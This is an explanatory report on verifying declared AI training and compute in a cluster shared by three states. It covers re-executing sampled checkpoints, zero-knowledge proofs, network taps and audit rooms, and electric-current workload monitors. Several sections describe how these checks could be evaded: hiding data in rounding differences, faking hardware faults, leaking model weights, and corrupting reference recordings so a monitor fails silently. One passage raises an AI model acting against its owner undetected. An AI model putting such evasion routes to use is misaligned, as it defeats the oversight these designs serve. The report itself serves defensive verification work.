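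Small forgeries are much harder to find. If one segment in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the partners would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. If just one of Breland's 10,000 segments is false, 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it, but the known attacks make this doubtful.

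Breland's run took 500,000 chip-hours, so each segment took 50, and checking 300 of them would take 15,000, or 3 per cent of the run. With ten times as many checkpoints, each segment would be a tenth as long and 300 checks would take only 0.3 per cent, but Breland would have to store ten petabytes of checkpoints. Shavit suggests that the trainer could disclose how far the weights moved in each segment, which would help the partners choose some of the segments to check instead of picking them all at random.

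### Why an honest repeat gives slightly different weights

Chips round the result of every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip splits a sum among thousands of processing units, and the order of the additions normally depends on which unit finishes first. Because the order affects rounding, two runs of the same code on the same data produce slightly different weights, and the differences grow as each adjustment builds on the last. The tolerance *ε* must be large enough for genuine logs to pass despite these differences, but setting it too high could let forged logs pass as well.

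The alternative is to fix the order of the additions, so that a re-run gives exactly the same numbers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measured the overhead of doing this when training a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model on eight H100 chips.

| Length of each training text | Usual time per step | Time with a fixed order | Slowdown |
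|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the delay comes from the backward pass through attention, the mechanism by which the model relates words to each other. In the backward pass, the program works backwards through the model after it has processed a text, calculating how to adjust each weight. Fixing the order makes the attention part of this pass 23 to 82 per cent slower, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a newer scheduling method, DASH, that runs 1.28 times as fast as the usual fixed-order version.

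Larger models raise a further difficulty because their operators often split each layer among the eight chips of one machine, which then have to add up their partial results. The existing ways to add them in a fixed order cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64 or 89 per cent. The Paris group suggests at one point that the method with the smaller cut could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time each step takes, and at another that the effect would probably be small because the chips calculate while they communicate. The group has not measured the effect on a full run.

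The partners may also want to re-run samples of a model's answers to requests, as Baker and colleagues propose. A model usually picks each word at random from several likely candidates, so the log has to include the seed for these choices. Even with the right seed, a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Answering requests involves no backward pass, so fixing the order should avoid the largest part of the slowdown seen in training, but the Paris measurements cover only training.

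A fixed order of operations doesn't help if the chips differ. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel add and round in different ways. Shavit suggests building one trusted cluster for each type of chip.

Faulty hardware can also make an honest log fail a check. Chips in large data centres occasionally produce a wrong number without raising an error, about once in 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to studies the Paris group cites. Breland's run would contain 5 to 50 such faults. If each affected a different segment, 300 checks would find 0.15 to 1.5 of them on average. A single wrong number may change the result too little to exceed the tolerance, but it would fail a test that requires an exact match. Nobody has a reliable way to tell such a fault from a deliberate change, so the three states would have to agree in advance on how many failures justify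 an accusation.

### A small cluster that all the owners trust

With re-execution, the owners have to trust a much smaller number of chips instead of all 10,000. Breland has to believe that the checking cluster won't leak Breland's files, and its partners have to believe that the cluster reports the true result. Shavit suggested that a neutral third party could run the cluster or that both sides could oversee it together. Lennart Heim also used the term "trusted cluster" in 2024, and later co-wrote the report by Baker and colleagues, which describes how the two sides might divide the work.

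In that description, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, so it has reason to believe the result. The prover controls everything that leaves. Its guards hold the outer room, where they can block cables and radio signals, possibly with metal shielding around the whole room. They also make sure operators carry no storage devices out, and they watch the screens. A guard might take a bribe, but Breland accepts that risk in its own data centres too.

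The division suits a prover that faces one verifier. In the joint cluster, Arden and Corvia check Breland's March run, and all three may swap roles in April. If Corvia supplied the chips, Arden would have to trust Corvia whenever a check run on them cleared Breland's log, and Breland would have to trust the same chips to check Arden's log. If the checking cluster stood beside the main one, Breland's guards would also be working in a foreign country.

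The chips themselves would be fairly cheap. A cluster of 64 could finish the 15,000 chip-hours of checks on Breland's run in about ten days. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, the chips would cost $1.9 million, compared with $300 million for the main cluster. In the earlier example, the owners declare 6.6 million chip-hours of work in a month. Repeating 3 per cent of that each month would take 275 chips, costing about $8 million. The buildings, guards and inspections would cost extra.

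Agreement would be harder to get, because the owners would have to settle on a supplier, a site, a guard force and the software that compares the weights. Their choice of supplier is also limited, because the checking cluster should use the same chips as the main one. If those are Nvidia chips, an owner that distrusts Nvidia has the same objection to both clusters. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say governments would have to start developing it early. Co-owners at least have a natural time to start, when they order the main cluster.

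*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design intended to avoid the need for both sides to agree on one machine. The prover and the verifier each provide hardware they trust, and both recompute the sampled work. The system then compares the results and releases them in a controlled way. The paper's full draft separates the powerful chips that do the recomputing from small, simple devices that hash files, compare results and limit what leaves the room. Only the simple devices have to be highly secure, and each side can build its own. Corvia could then use chips it had bought itself, though they would still have to reproduce the main cluster's arithmetic closely enough.

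### Proving a step without handing over the files

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a checking cluster. Breland would keep its data and weights private, and its partners would receive a short file proving that the training followed the agreed procedure. In the same draft, recomputation in an isolated room is plan A, and zero-knowledge proof is a "tentative plan B" to adopt if the technique matures.

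Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the most detailed design for large models. Before training, Breland publishes one hash that covers the training data, the starting weights, and a private description of a single training step, which includes the model's architecture and the order of all additions. During training, Breland's chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, that means 756 hashes and about 35 gigabytes of hashed data per step.

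Breland must later be able to reveal a single number without revealing the rest, so these hashes are the roots of Merkle trees rather than simple hashes of whole files. Suppose a file has four parts, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each part, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results together to get the root. To show that B belongs to the file, Breland reveals B, the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. Anyone can then recalculate the root. Doubling the number of parts adds only one hash to what Breland must reveal, so a file with a billion parts needs about 30.

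A check during the run then works as follows:

1. Before training, the verifier picks a secret random seed and hands over its hash. It reveals the seed only after Breland's record is final, and the seed determines which steps Breland has to prove. Breland can't prepare for the choice, and the verifier can't change it later.
2. Breland loads the stored weights for a selected step and repeats the step on its own chips.
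3. A checking program, which everyone can read, takes the intermediate results as private input. It confirms that they match the roots from the original run, and then recalculates a random selection of the numbers.
4. The program produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which the verifier can check in milliseconds on a laptop.

The proof system translates every calculation into equations that hold only if the result is correct. A single multiplication and addition, with the rounding that the chip applies, takes about 90 equations. One training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations, which 1,024 chips would need 174 years to prove at the speed the Paris group assumes. The design therefore samples inside the step as well. It recalculates 4,605 random entries of most large tables of results, which, by the same formula as before, leaves a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰ of missing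 an error that affects 1 per cent of the entries. The proof then takes about seven hours.

The design includes two other proofs. One covers the first step, which runs on data that the verifier picks at random, and shows that Breland's description matches what its chips do. The other enforces a limit that Breland declares in advance, for example on the total number of operations. Each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total, and the program can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit.

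All of this shows that Breland's records are consistent with each other. The design also needs an independent record of the traffic between the machines to show that the calculations took place on the cluster at the time.

### What the Paris group measured and what it estimated

The largest run in the paper used a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips and tested only the slowdown from adding numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues produced no proof of any training run. Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B assume a training budget of $100 million.

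| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of additions | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured at 7 billion parameters, applied unchanged to 405 billion |
| Hashing during the run | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that is not yet optimised |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | 81 terabytes, under 0.1% | Calculation |
| Total burden on the trainer | about 2–10% | Sum of the above |
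| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, $14,000 | Estimate |
| Mixed programme of checks, 10 of them on full steps | $326,000 | Estimate |
| 500 to 1,000 random checks against any kind of cheating | $7–14 million | Estimate |

The last two rows greatly affect the conclusion. The paper's headline figure includes the $326,000 programme, which consists mostly of small checks on single operations, but the paper's formal security analysis uses the example of 1,000 randomly chosen steps. Checking that many leaves about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing a run in which 1 per cent of the steps are false. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about 14 per cent of the training budget, more than everything else combined, and would take 7.2 million chip-hours, which is all that Arden's 10,000 chips can supply in a month. The cheaper programme is better suited to narrow claims. The group thinks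 $15,000 to $25,000 would be enough to show only that a run stayed below a declared number of operations.

The backward pass is the greatest uncertainty. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model, even one with a million parameters, in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The Paris group calls this the riskiest part of its plan and says failure would force a redesign.

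Earlier systems proved less. zkLLM can prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters gave a certain output, and VeriLoRA can prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model of that size in about 250 seconds. Both first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the chips performed. That difference is tolerable when checking whether a model gave a certain answer, but a training log has to match what the chips did.

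The group expects a deployable prototype in about 36 months and lists 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, or mixture-of-experts architectures, which activate only some parts of a model for each word. Many of the most capable models use at least one of these, so the first version would apply to only part of the work on an advanced cluster.

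### Choosing between the two

A zero-knowledge proof would in theory protect Breland's secrets better, but the advantage is smaller on a shared cluster because Breland's files are already in Arden. Breland's partners would learn the number of layers in its model and its rough size, but no weights or data would enter a room full of other states' equipment. The proof would hide the files from Arden's inspectors but not from its technicians, so Breland would also need a secure enclave. It would have to repeat the selected steps inside that enclave, where they would run more slowly.

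Re-execution currently takes much less computing than a proof. In the example, checking 300 segments takes 3 per cent of the original work, and the trainer can avoid the slowdown from running operations in a fixed order if its partners accept small numerical differences. Proving a training step takes far more computing than running it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the proof takes seven hours on 1,024 chips, while the step takes a few seconds on the 16,384 chips that Meta used. But with proofs, the owners don't have to agree on, build and guard a separate cluster, which may matter more to them than the extra computing.

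Neither method is ready for states that distrust each other. Re-execution can already use ordinary training software to repeat a segment from a checkpoint, but it lacks a test that a determined forger can't defeat and a place where all sides will run it. Zero-knowledge proofs would rest on firmer mathematics, but their central component doesn't exist. Three states that wanted to check each other's logs within a year or two would have to start with re-execution. They could still switch to zero-knowledge proofs later if every owner hashed its records in a format that works with both methods.

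### A sound log covers only one model

If the log passes every check, Arden and Corvia have good evidence that the weather model came from the declared data and code, and that its last checkpoint is the file in the safety test. This evidence covers only the chain of hashes that Breland chose to hand over. If Breland secretly trained a second model on other chips in March, that run would have its own chain and would not change any hash in the first. Shavit likewise points out that companies could not prove they had trained nothing else by publishing hashes of their training logs.

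The 100,000 chip-hours missing from the earlier example leave room for such a run. By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, would take about 87,000 chip-hours on H100s at full speed. Chips seldom get close to full speed in practice, and at 40 per cent of it the run would need about 218,000 chip-hours.

Shavit addresses this with the first part of his scheme, in which chips save hashes at random moments. Each hash has to match a declared log, and one that doesn't suggests hidden work. A GPT-3-sized run that lasted 30 days would occupy at least 121 of the 10,000 chips. If each chip saved a hash every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those 121, or about 1.15 per cent of the cluster, would hold at least one from the run. By the sampling formula, inspectors who examined 200 random chips a month would have a 90 per cent chance of finding one of these chips. They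 would check each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so two or three could do this work.

This part depends on the chipmaker, such as Nvidia, to write and sign firmware that saves the hashes. The same chips can also run climate simulations and other scientific programs, which have no model weights to save, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell these jobs from training. He would therefore exempt some chips at first, and his guarantee would cover only chips whose owner agreed to monitoring. On a cluster that three states use for science as well as AI, the exempt share could be large.

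Baker and colleagues would instead rely on compute accounting, which compares the compute declared in checked logs with a total measured from outside through network traffic or power consumption.

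## Recording all traffic in and out of a cluster

A hidden training run is of little use until its results leave the building, so two linked designs from 2026 would record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. A verifier could later demand an explanation for any part of that traffic. Cankaya and colleagues describe the recording equipment in their paper on fingerprinting a cluster's traffic. Cankaya's later working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, adds a room for auditing the records. Cankaya invited experts to point out mistakes in the draft, and several readers did.

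### Why only the glass has to be trusted

Both designs assume that two rival states will not trust the same complex chip. In the draft, each side is a government working with all its domestic companies, so neither side's chipmakers can count as neutral. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are hard to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals would both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A 2026 survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

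Each side would therefore use its own chips, and the wiring would let each check what the other's chips send. Both sides would need to be able to inspect only the simple parts that control where signals can go. Data centres send much of their data as light through glass fibres. A splitter is two fibres with their cores fused, so that some of the light in one passes into the other. A data diode lets light through in one direction only. Enclosures stop radio waves and other signals from bypassing the cables.

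None of these parts computes anything, so an inspector only has to confirm with a microscope that a splitter is glass with no hidden electronics. If that isn't enough, either side can remove a splitter without warning, replace it with a spare and take it apart in a laboratory.

Suppose Arden owned the cluster alone and Breland wanted to check it, as both designs assume. Breland's device calculates hashes of Arden's traffic and sends them to Breland. Arden fears that the device will send more than hashes, so a splitter on the outgoing fibre gives Arden a copy of the signal. Arden calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with those in the signal. Arden also receives the signal and retransmits it from its own equipment, to remove anything hidden in the timing or form of the light. That would give Arden a chance to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns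 a copy of the new signal to Breland's device.

Random numbers raise a similar difficulty, because network messages contain some values that the sender can choose freely and could use to hide information. The gateway in the fingerprinting paper overwrites these values with random ones that neither side controls. Each side picks a number and hands over its hash before either reveals its number. The gateway then compares the numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If Arden picked 0110 and Breland 1010, the result is 1100. Arden couldn't steer the result, because it had to commit to its number before seeing Breland's.

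### One request, from the cable to the audit room

When a user sends a question to a model running in Arden, the request arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. Between the gateway and the chips, a network tap copies the request along with everything else in the cable. The tap collects packets, the small units in which networks send data, into groups of an agreed size and hashes each group, without identifying where one request ends and the next begins. The model's answer leaves through the same cable, and the tap hashes it in the same way.

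The hashes reach both states at almost the same time, and each state stores them with their time of arrival. Arden keeps the data behind them, or whatever it needs to reproduce that data. It also lists what the hashes cover, for example that hashes 4,001 to 4,020 cover the answer to request 88. An audit can test this list, so Breland doesn't have to take it on trust.

Weeks later, Breland picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an audit room inside Arden's data centre. Arden has to supply the data behind those hashes, along with the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the calculation exactly. The room holds three small clusters, one trusted by Arden, one by Breland and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three.

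Each cluster reassembles the packets, checks them against the hashes, runs the model on the question and compares the result with the recorded answer. It can then apply any tests the two states have agreed on, such as checking whether the model is on an approved list. Because Arden keeps the data, Breland can also apply a better test to the records years later.

Breland can use a fast commercial chip for this without trusting it, because a small device that Breland owns sends the chip the question but withholds the recorded answer. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation correctly to produce a result that would pass.

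The room releases a result only when the three clusters agree. If they disagree, the two states have to investigate. If the clusters find nothing wrong, Breland receives only the hashes it asked about. If Arden can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check. A different answer from a repeated calculation is harder to interpret, because Arden may have given false settings or a machine may have malfunctioned.

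This method is designed for a cluster that answers requests. In training, thousands of chips exchange intermediate results that never cross the cluster's boundary. Breland's March run would appear in the record mainly as data and code going in and a file of weights coming out. The states would need taps on the much faster links between machines, or a training log, to follow what happened in between. Cankaya suggests starting with the checks on requests and relying on tests of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

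### When cheating stops paying

Hardly any system can stop a powerful state from cheating even once. The draft aims lower, at making it a bad bet, and borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary will cheat if it can, but wants to avoid being seen to cheat. It is deterred when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating.

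Suppose Corvia paid $100 million of the $300 million for the chips in Arden, would lose that money if its partners expelled it, and would gain $20 million from a month of hidden work. To deter it, the partners need more than a 20 per cent chance of catching it. If Corvia cheated every month, with an independent 20 per cent risk of being caught each time, the chance of catching it within a year would be 93 per cent. Cankaya therefore considers a covert adversary far cheaper to defend against than an open one, which can fail a hundred times and try again. A covert adversary can't risk a single failure, though it could rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment.

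The condition works only if the partners treat an alarm as evidence of cheating. Suppose the checks would catch Corvia 30 per cent of the time. Its expected loss from cheating would be $30 million, which is more than it would gain. If the partners dismissed half of these alarms as malfunctions, the expected loss would fall to $15 million, which is less than the gain.

They would have many malfunctions to blame. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which would mean about five a day in Arden. But an agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation. The draft calls for tests to find out which false alarms are typical, and for an agreed procedure for gradually disclosing more until the parties can tell error from malice, but it doesn't specify what that procedure would contain.

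A reader of Cankaya's draft called this its least developed part. Some of the proposed audit tests rely on AI systems to judge what a model was used for, and these will sometimes be wrong. The reader argued that a cheat could hide among the false alarms, and that no diplomatic procedure can make up for a detector that produces too many of them. This objection seems right for judgements about purpose, but it matters less for checking that data match a hash, because an honest prover with intact records should always pass that check.

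Another reader pointed out that both parties in the draft are groups of people. The risk of being caught might not deter an AI model acting against its owner's wishes, and the model's traffic would still match its hashes.

### Targets, measurements and drawings

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the chips in Arden, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. The equipment should also fit existing clusters, use parts already on the market and take weeks or months to install.

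Storage is the only cost the fingerprinting paper works out in detail. A cluster of 100,000 chips that only answered requests might produce 200 million tokens a second. In the most wasteful common format, each token takes up about 200 bytes, so a year's record would fill 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for it would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes for the hashes.

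A tenth of that for Arden would be about €2.3 million, which is most of the money available under the stricter target and doesn't include the taps. But the estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and better formats could shrink the record by several orders of magnitude. Costs could also be higher than estimated, because nobody has published what the traffic of an AI data centre consists of. The draft's cost estimate for the taps holds only if the real traffic is no more than about 100 times what the answers alone would produce.

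The parts of the system are at very different stages.

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy and time-stamp traffic | On sale; the German stock exchange used 60 in Frankfurt |
| Optical splitters | Standard parts, but engineers are still testing them for the fastest links inside a cluster |
| Removing hidden information from traffic | Researchers did this at 100 gigabits per second with a reprogrammed switch; no version with fixed circuits exists |
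| The gateway in the fingerprinting paper | A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second |
| Repeating a model's answers exactly | Shown for a model with 4 billion parameters, using slow software |
| Audit room with three parties' clusters | Design only |
| Alarm for disagreements between the two sides' devices | Open question |

The simulation was about 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit cable, a typical connection at the edge of a data centre. Dedicated hardware should close that gap, since stock exchanges and armies already process traffic at such speeds, but Cankaya and colleagues write that "empirical validation of the setup is still required". They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with one AI server, one gateway and one audit server.

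The stock exchange is a better precedent for the taps than for the whole design. Its traders may try to hide what they do, as a prover might, but everyone there accepts the exchange's equipment. Using two sets of equipment that monitor each other is new, and nobody has yet tested it against a skilled attacker.

### Guards and leaks

Both designs depend on people guarding the building. If Arden could run one extra cable or radio link out of the cluster, the tap's record would be incomplete and nobody would know. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors would examine the optical parts, the sensors and any seals at random. Cankaya doubts that seals or tamper-proof cases will replace guards in the foreseeable future, if ever.

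Even with perfect guarding, some information could leave unnoticed in traffic that looks normal. The model's answers could carry by far the most. Repeated calculations can differ slightly because of rounding, so a verifier that tolerates small differences leaves room for a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the cluster in Arden would need about 46 days. These are worst cases, in which every chip answers requests at full speed and the cheat controls every answer. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day from the larger cluster.

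If the cluster's computations could be repeated exactly, there would be almost no room to hide data in its answers. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would require control over every piece of software on the cluster, much of it closed-source, and would push serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common programs for answering requests already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses fully deterministic code. The reader accepted this for answering requests but not for training.

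The paper's gateway doesn't limit hidden information entering the cluster. It also can't detect a secret calculation whose useful result is only a few words long. For such calculations, Cankaya and colleagues refer to separate checks on how much work the chips did.

The audit room creates the opposite risk, because computers that Breland controls would handle Arden's weights and its users' data. A leak of a few bits could matter there, although a leak that small from the main cluster would be no use for copying a model. Breland could also program its computers to report faults deliberately, revealing one bit each time, so the states would have to agree how many faults to tolerate. The room might need only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but an agreement covering many data centres would need many such rooms. Cankaya lists as open questions how to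 power the room, install each side's machines and feed in data securely.

Links between sites are another weakness. A reader asked whether the system would rule out training one model across several data centres, since the traffic between them is heavy and passes through cables that are hard to guard. Cankaya suggested randomly sampling that traffic from links the prover couldn't predict, but expected clusters to become so large that few developers would need to split a run. Scher and Thiergart, however, observe that developers are learning to split runs across data centres.

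The taps record traffic only at clusters where they are installed, so they would miss hidden clusters. When a reader objected that rivals would still need a trusted way to track chips, Cankaya agreed that hidden clusters matter greatly but left them outside the draft's scope, as a problem more political than technical.

### Plan A and its critics

Network taps are also part of the best-known recent plan for an AI treaty, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which neither country has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Each country would have to be able to show that its chips were answering requests and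 not training new models.

In a published assessment of the plan's compute verification, a self-described non-expert asked whether each measure could make forbidden training 1,000 times slower. The plan's goal is to leave as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power unmonitored, so if training on monitored chips were slowed by more than a factor of 1,000, the unmonitored chips would matter more.

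The simplest measure would be to remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining connections. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack could still answer requests, but it would need about 28 hours to send one full update of a trillion-parameter model. However, some training methods send far less data, and by a rough calculation the limit might slow training only tenfold. Nobody has measured how well these methods work across thousands of racks.

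The plan would also wipe the racks' memory regularly, so that any secret run would lose its progress. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for samples of it, which the rack can return in time only if it stored the data. The engineering firm Amodo Design found in a first test that wiping would take about 24 hours per rack and could leave more than 100 terabytes untouched. A contributor to the plan replied that moving the storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to less than an hour.

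The reviewer noted that repeating a calculation from tapped traffic proves that a certain program turned the recorded input into the recorded output, but somebody still has to decide whether that program was training a model. The contributor answered that the plan would allow only approved code and weights, so inspectors would only have to compare the program with a list. That is a good answer for a treaty that permits little else, but it would not suit a shared cluster where the owners run new programs every week.

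The reviewer was more worried about secrets. An audit computer leaking one kilobit a second would take about 250 years to leak a trillion-parameter model, but only half a minute to leak a page describing a new training method. The contributor agreed that this was an open question.

The reviewer was unusually hopeful about zero-knowledge proofs. In experiments on tiny models, proving a calculation took over a million times as long as doing it. But if the verifier asked for a proof of only one token in a billion, 0.1 per cent of the chips could produce the proofs. During the discussion, the reviewer found a mistake and raised the estimate of how much data could get through unproved from a few gigabytes to tens of terabytes. That is enough for many copies of a trillion-parameter model, but the reviewer still thought it tolerable. In an update to version 0.2 of the MIRI draft, its author also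 admitted underestimating how soon such proofs could make the audit room unnecessary.

All of these routes still need a lot of engineering. Amodo Design is building prototypes for the plan's taps and repeated calculations. It divided the work into 17 parts and found only four active, according to *Fides*, an open-source software model of a tap. Algorism otherwise admires the plan but argues that its weakest point is conduct rather than technology.

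### What co-owners already have

As joint buyers, Arden, Breland and Corvia can write the guards into their contract and install the taps during construction. When one owner checks another, the third owner could supply the third computer in the audit room. Both designs assume that whoever runs the building may cheat, so Breland and Corvia would not have to trust the host's account of what passed through the cables.

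The deterrence condition affects the two owners less equally. Expulsion would end Corvia's access to the chips, but Arden would still have them on its territory. The same chance of being caught might therefore deter Corvia but not Arden, unless Arden had something else to lose.

Both designs are for a cluster with a single prover, which owns the machines, keeps a copy of all the traffic and must account for every hash. The tap usually sits just after the gateway has decrypted the traffic, so on a shared cluster whoever kept the copy could read the other owners' data. Cankaya and colleagues also describe a version for data centres that encrypt their internal links, in which the tap hashes the encrypted data and the prover keeps the keys. They don't discuss what happens when three provers hold different keys and none of them will explain some of the traffic.

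## Measuring a chip's electric current to check its declared work

A network tap at the edge of a cluster records messages, so it reveals little about what the chips do between messages. Measuring the chips' electric current can provide some of this missing information, because a chip draws more current while it calculates than while it waits for data, and the pattern depends on the program. Partners can measure the current from outside the chip with their own equipment. The chip's built-in sensors also report power use, but the operator's software reads them and could falsify the figures.

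In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tested whether measuring a chip's electric current can reveal undeclared work, using a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson knew of no earlier experiment that compared a chip's external signals only with recordings of its permitted work.

### Recording what is permitted

Earlier experiments trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples from an H200 running 17 open language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, answering requests and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not among its examples. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip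 adjusted the model's weights. But when they tested a type of disguised training that the examples did not include, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent until they added a rule for it.

Kimpson's method needs no examples of prohibited work. The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart, who suggested giving an inspector temporary access to the code in a data centre. The inspector confirms that the chips are running an approved program and records their power draw and other readings. The inspector doesn't need to see the code again as long as later readings match this record, but any mismatch has to be explained.

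For the experiment, Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil around the chip's power cable. The coil picks up changes in the current's magnetic field, so it does not register a steady current. A digitiser took about 200,000 readings a second, and the 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. Reading users' prompts, generating answers and idling counted as permitted work, and all training counted as prohibited.

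Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each window with 25 numbers, such as how the signal's strength was spread over different frequencies. Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest to the windows of permitted work. This is a one-class model, which learns what a single category looks like. It repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers at random and divides the windows at a random value of that number, until every window is separated from the others. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to separate than a typical one, which has many near neighbours. The forest repeats this process 500 times with different random choices and combines the results into a score for how unusual a window is.

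Kimpson scored separate recordings of permitted work and set the threshold for suspicious scores at the level that 5 per cent of their windows exceeded. The monitor flags any window that scores above it. An alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged, and it ends after five in a row stay below the threshold. In continuous monitoring, the windows overlap and a new one starts every second.

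### What the monitor found

The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including windows from five attempts to disguise it. Kimpson measured this on recordings from the days spent developing the method, although the model had not used any of the windows containing prohibited training.

In a stricter trial on a separate test day, Kimpson mixed 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes, into permitted work. He excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of these, an alarm was already active when the episode began, and Kimpson counted them as detected only where the monitor had flagged few of the windows between episodes. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, which is about the shortest possible because a new window arrives every second and an alarm needs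 three windows.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Changing the threshold or the number of flagged windows needed for an alarm made little difference to these results.

However, the margin between permitted and prohibited work was thin. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled permitted work had a window that scored only 0.658. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, so a few exceeded 0.658. Kimpson also did not adapt the evasion attempts to the monitor, but a state's engineers presumably would.

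Kimpson also tried classifiers built with Gargiulo and Kulp's method and data. One missed a hidden run completely. Another, also fitted to disguised training, caught that run but mistook all of the prompt reading for training. These results show that a classifier fitted to one set of recordings can fail unpredictably on another, even with the same type of chip. They are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the two experiments processed their signals differently.

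### Loud and silent failures

The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings of permitted work. If they omit a permitted workload, the monitor flags that workload as suspicious. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but the partners would notice and could record the missing workload.

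An operator who corrupts the reference can make the monitor fail silently, missing hidden training while raising no alarm on permitted work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. With one badly assembled reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it looked better than the working version.

Partners can look for silent failures by running some training they know about and checking that the monitor flags it. In such a test, the working monitor flagged every window, while the one with the badly assembled reference flagged 0.17 per cent of them. A monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training, as happened with some corrupted references. Kimpson therefore recommends tests that resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training might.

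Kimpson also wants inspectors to witness the recording of the reference. Nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead with a template similarly have to establish first that the template is a real warhead. Kimpson wants the recording spread over several days as well. In a smaller trial, when the reference came from one session, the check flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of that session.

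### False alarms on thousands of chips

If 1,000 chips each had their own monitor and independently raised false alarms at a rate of one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 114 alarms an hour. The 10,000 chips in Arden would produce about 1,140 an hour. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, 190 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

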